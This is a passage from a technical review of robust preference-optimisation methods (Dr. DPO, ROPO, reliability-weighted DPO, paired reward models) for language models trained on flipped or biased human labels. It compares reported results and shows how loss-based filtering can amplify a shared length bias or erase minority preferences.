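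At the default of β′ = 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss maximises the average of p, exactly as the sigmoid loss does, so results for Dr. DPO are further evidence for the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.2 percent without flips to 58.8 percent with 40 percent flips, while plain DPO's fell from 63.6 to 55.2 percent. Dr. DPO therefore kept 54 percent of its lead over chance, and plain DPO kept 38 percent. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7 to 61.7 percent as the flips increased. Flips are unlikely to have improved the answers, so the win rates probably vary for other reasons.

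Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that do not redescend. That would follow if the average covered only the contaminated pairs, because the extra factor would then cancel. But the formula above averages over the whole dataset, so the influence of a strongly contradicted label does go to zero.

ROPO's loss, which mixes sigmoid and logistic losses, gives every label at least a small influence. The table shows a label's influence under each loss, relative to that of a label on a pair with a margin of zero.

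| Loss | Margin 2 | Margin 0 | Margin −1 | Margin −3 | Margin −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.24 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO with γ = 2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Liang and colleagues argue for keeping some of the logistic loss because the sigmoid part drives every preference towards certainty, while the logistic part preserves the softer preferences that reflect disagreement. They suggest that preserving these preferences could avoid discrimination against minorities.

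During training, ROPO also removes the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new answers to the discarded prompts and adds pairs that rank an original answer above a new one. When 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped, Mistral-7B trained with plain DPO won 82.7 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. ROPO's loss alone raised this to 86.3 percent, adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7. In this test the loss contributed about twice as much as filtering, though the paper calls filtering the most effective part.

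On a summarisation dataset, 60 percent of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, so the filter removed two correct labels for every three wrong ones. Among the pairs with the highest plain DPO loss, only about 34 percent were flipped. A theorem in the paper partly explains why it is hard to identify flipped labels by their loss. If judges split 60 to 40 on two pairs and the flip rate is 30 percent, plain DPO gives a flipped label a higher loss than a correct one only when the model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values, and a model in the middle of training is rarely that accurate.

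### A flip probability for each pair

The loss that Xu and colleagues proposed in December 2025 is the one that conservative DPO approximates, −log((1 − e)p + e(1 − p)), with a separate flip probability e estimated for each pair. The push towards the recorded label is then

(1 − p) · (1 − 2e)p / ((1 − 2e)p + e)

When e is zero, this is plain DPO. For a pair where the model favours neither answer (p = 0.5), the push is 0.4 at e = 0.1, zero at e = 0.5 and −0.4 at e = 0.9. When e is above 0.5, training therefore moves the policy towards the answer marked as worse.

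A small logistic model predicts e from the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their reward scores. It uses only the averages and absolute differences of these quantities, so e does not depend on which answer was marked as better. The model can represent annotators who make more mistakes when the answers differ greatly in length, but not annotators who always choose the longer one. If the longer answer is better half the time, the best the model can do for such annotators is to set e to one half and ignore those pairs.

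The guarantee for the policy requires correct flip probabilities. A second guarantee, that the estimates of those probabilities converge, requires a policy that already predicts clean preferences correctly. In practice, the algorithm trains the flip model first in a warm-up stage, then alternates between training the policy and the flip model.

The experiments suited the method well because the label errors followed a learnable rule. The researchers generated flips from a logistic model of the same kinds of feature and reversed every label whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8. The training method then used only the length features. The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on unflipped test pairs.

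| Dataset and loss | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, plain DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, flip probability per pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Golden HH, plain DPO | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Golden HH, flip probability per pair | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The curve stays almost flat because a model that learns the rule can flip the wrong labels back. At a flip rate of 20 percent on Golden HH, accuracy was 97 to 99 percent with the warm-up and 77 to 85 percent without it. Good estimates of the flip probabilities help, but the experiment does not show that real annotators' errors follow a pattern the method can find.

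### What one label can reveal

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also proves a limit on every method that tries to find flips from one label per pair. The proof considers a detector that already knows the true reward margins. An annotator chooses an answer with the Bradley-Terry probability, and the recorded label either matches that choice or reverses it. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess about a pair with margin d is wrong with probability

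1 / (1 + e^|d|)

A margin of 3 gives an error of 4.7 percent, so even this ideal detector would misjudge about 4,700 labels in 100,000 such pairs. To get every label right, the number of pairs n times e^(−|d|) must be small, which requires every margin to exceed roughly log n. For 100,000 pairs, log n is 11.5, a margin at which judges would prefer the better answer 99.999 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs with one label each raises the required margin.

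Bayes' rule shows how a filter would perform if 10 percent of labels flipped at random and a perfect model flagged every label that contradicted its prediction.

| Share of judges who prefer the better answer | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that had flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 11% | 92% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 42% | 14% |

On the closest pairs, six of every seven flagged labels are honest choices by the minority. A better model or score cannot separate these from flips, because an honest minority choice and a flip produce the same label on the same pair. A filter can achieve high precision only if it is limited to clear-cut pairs.

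That restriction is less serious than it may seem. The theorem rules out a complete list of flipped labels, but a reward model could still learn the right ranking without one. Wrong labels on clear-cut pairs conflict most with what the model has learned.

### Reliability weights

The method gives each label a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the label's probability to wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that label. A label counts fully at w = 1, has no effect at w = 0.5 and counts as reversed at w = 0. Training starts with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread, lowers the weight of labels that the model's predictions contradict by more than a set threshold, and retrains with the new weights. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 for every label that matches the model's prediction.

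For a linear model with enough data and strong enough preferences, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this method finds nearly all the flips and the right direction for the reward, even if a fixed share of labels is flipped. The proof assumes that the first DPO fit already points in nearly the right direction. This should hold when flips are random and features are evenly spread, but it may not when flips depend on a feature. If annotators' labels exactly match some other reward, DPO learns that reward and no label contradicts it, so the weights correct nothing.

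The table gives the angle, in radians, between the learned and true reward weights in the paper's simulations. Flip rates were 10 to 40 percent in the first two rows and 5 or 10 percent in the last.

| Which labels flip | Plain DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | Training on the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.383 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Depends on an unrelated feature | 0.591 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
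| Only on clear-cut pairs | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

When only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, the method found 95 percent of the flips, wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the other labels, and removed most of the error in direction. It removed about 6 percent of the excess error when the flips depended on a feature. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, an advantage a developer may not have.

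The win rate of a language model trained with reliability weighting did not fall as the flip rate rose. With no added flips, the model won 52.8 percent of comparisons against DPO trained on unflipped labels in the two-pass UltraFeedback experiment described earlier. It won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 percent at flip rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Plain DPO won only 34.5 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent.

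Detecting flipped labels can explain only part of this. The method flagged 30 to 31 percent of the flipped labels, but also 11 to 13 percent of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 10 percent, about three quarters of the labels it flagged were therefore correct. *PLC-DPO*, which mixes each label with its reverse according to the model's margin, did just as well, scoring 54.0 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also beat plain DPO on data without added flips. A general benefit from softening the loss on contradicted labels would explain these results better than accurate detection would.

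The paper states that its theorems do not cover this experiment either. The settings used for the language model lower the weight of suspect labels but never reverse them.

### Two reward models that filter for each other

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes by keeping the labels that agree with them. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. Before each pass, the method sorts the data from large margins to small, so that both models train on the easy pairs first.

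With 40 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF flipped, the better of the two models scored 74.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 64.4 percent for a standard reward model. On HH-RLHF's own test set, the gain was only about one point. Tests on RewardBench with individual parts of the method removed show which parts produced the improvement.

| Training method, 40% flips | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
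| Standard reward model | 64.4% |
| One model that filters for itself | 67.6% |
| One model, sorted data, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models that filter for each other, unsorted data | 72.3% |
| Two models, sorted data | 74.4% |

Filtering with a second model was clearly better than self-filtering. But sorting the data alone, without removing any labels, gave about seven of the ten points.

The method also did not make the HH-RLHF model much more resistant to flips. The model scored 77.6 percent without added flips, so with them it kept 88 percent of its lead over chance, about the same share as the standard model. The evidence of resistance was stronger on the cleaner Skywork-Reward data, where the paired models kept 54 percent of their lead and the standard model kept 31 percent.

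Cross-checking removes mistakes that the two models make independently, such as when only one has memorised a wrong label. It does not help when both have learned the same mistake from the same annotators.

### When the model shares the annotators' bias

All of these methods treat a label's disagreement with the model as a sign that the label is wrong, but if the model has learned a systematic bias, the labels that contradict that bias are the correct ones.

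In the earlier example of annotators who favour long answers, 62 percent of labels are wrong when the worse answer is longer, and 18 percent are wrong when the better answer is longer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of each kind. A reward model trained on them learns to score the longer answer higher in every pair, and a filter then removes every label that favours the shorter answer.

| Pairs | Wrong labels before filtering | Wrong labels after filtering |
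|---|---|---|
| Worse answer is longer | 620 of 1,000 | 620 of 620 |
| Better answer is longer | 180 of 1,000 | 0 of 820 |
| All | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 620 of 1,440 (43%) |

The filter removes 180 wrong labels and 380 correct ones. Every remaining label favours the longer answer, so the next round of training makes the model more certain that longer is better. A method that reverses suspect labels does more damage, because it turns the 380 correct labels into wrong ones instead of removing them. A redescending loss has a similar effect without an explicit filter. As the model becomes more certain that longer is better, the correct labels that favour the shorter answer have less influence on training.

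Plain DPO also learns the wrong preference here, but it retains some of the uncertainty in the data. Its learned probability for the longer answer stays near 62 percent on the first kind of pair, and a few hundred corrected labels could still reverse the preference. After filtering, that probability approaches 100 percent.

The same process can erase a minority view that is not an error. If 40 percent of people prefer a blunt answer and 60 percent a gentle one, a filter that removes labels the majority contradicts leaves a dataset in which everyone prefers the gentle answer. Training loss and agreement with the remaining labels both improve, so the cleaning appears successful by the usual measures.

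### Repeated labels and a trusted sample

Asking several people about each pair provides evidence that one label cannot. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the majority of three independent labels on a clear-cut pair is wrong only about 10 percent of the time. Repeated labels also show which pairs are close calls, so a developer can leave an even split alone instead of looking for the wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that a label's partial reliability, as opposed to a simple flip, cannot be estimated for each pair without repeated labels or further assumptions.

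If 66 percent of labels on a pair favour one answer, the votes alone do not show whether judges are divided or whether they mostly agree and 30 percent of their labels were flipped. Asking the same people again would help distinguish these cases.

Correcting a bias that the voters share requires labels from a source without that bias, not more votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5 percent of the data to estimate the overall noise rate. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the 5,000 new labels would measure a 20 percent error rate to within about one percentage point. However, a topic that makes up 1 percent of the data would get only about 50 of them. If 60 percent of that topic's labels were wrong, the estimate would have a standard error of 7 points, too large to show reliably that most of them were wrong.

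Aiming part of the trusted sample at suspected biases is more efficient. Relabelling 200 pairs in which the worse answer seems to be longer would measure an error rate of 62 percent with a standard error of 3.4 points, enough to show that most of those labels are wrong. A developer could then correct for length directly, or use the trusted labels to start training in the right direction before any filter runs. A stronger model can safely replace experts only if it doesn't also favour long answers.
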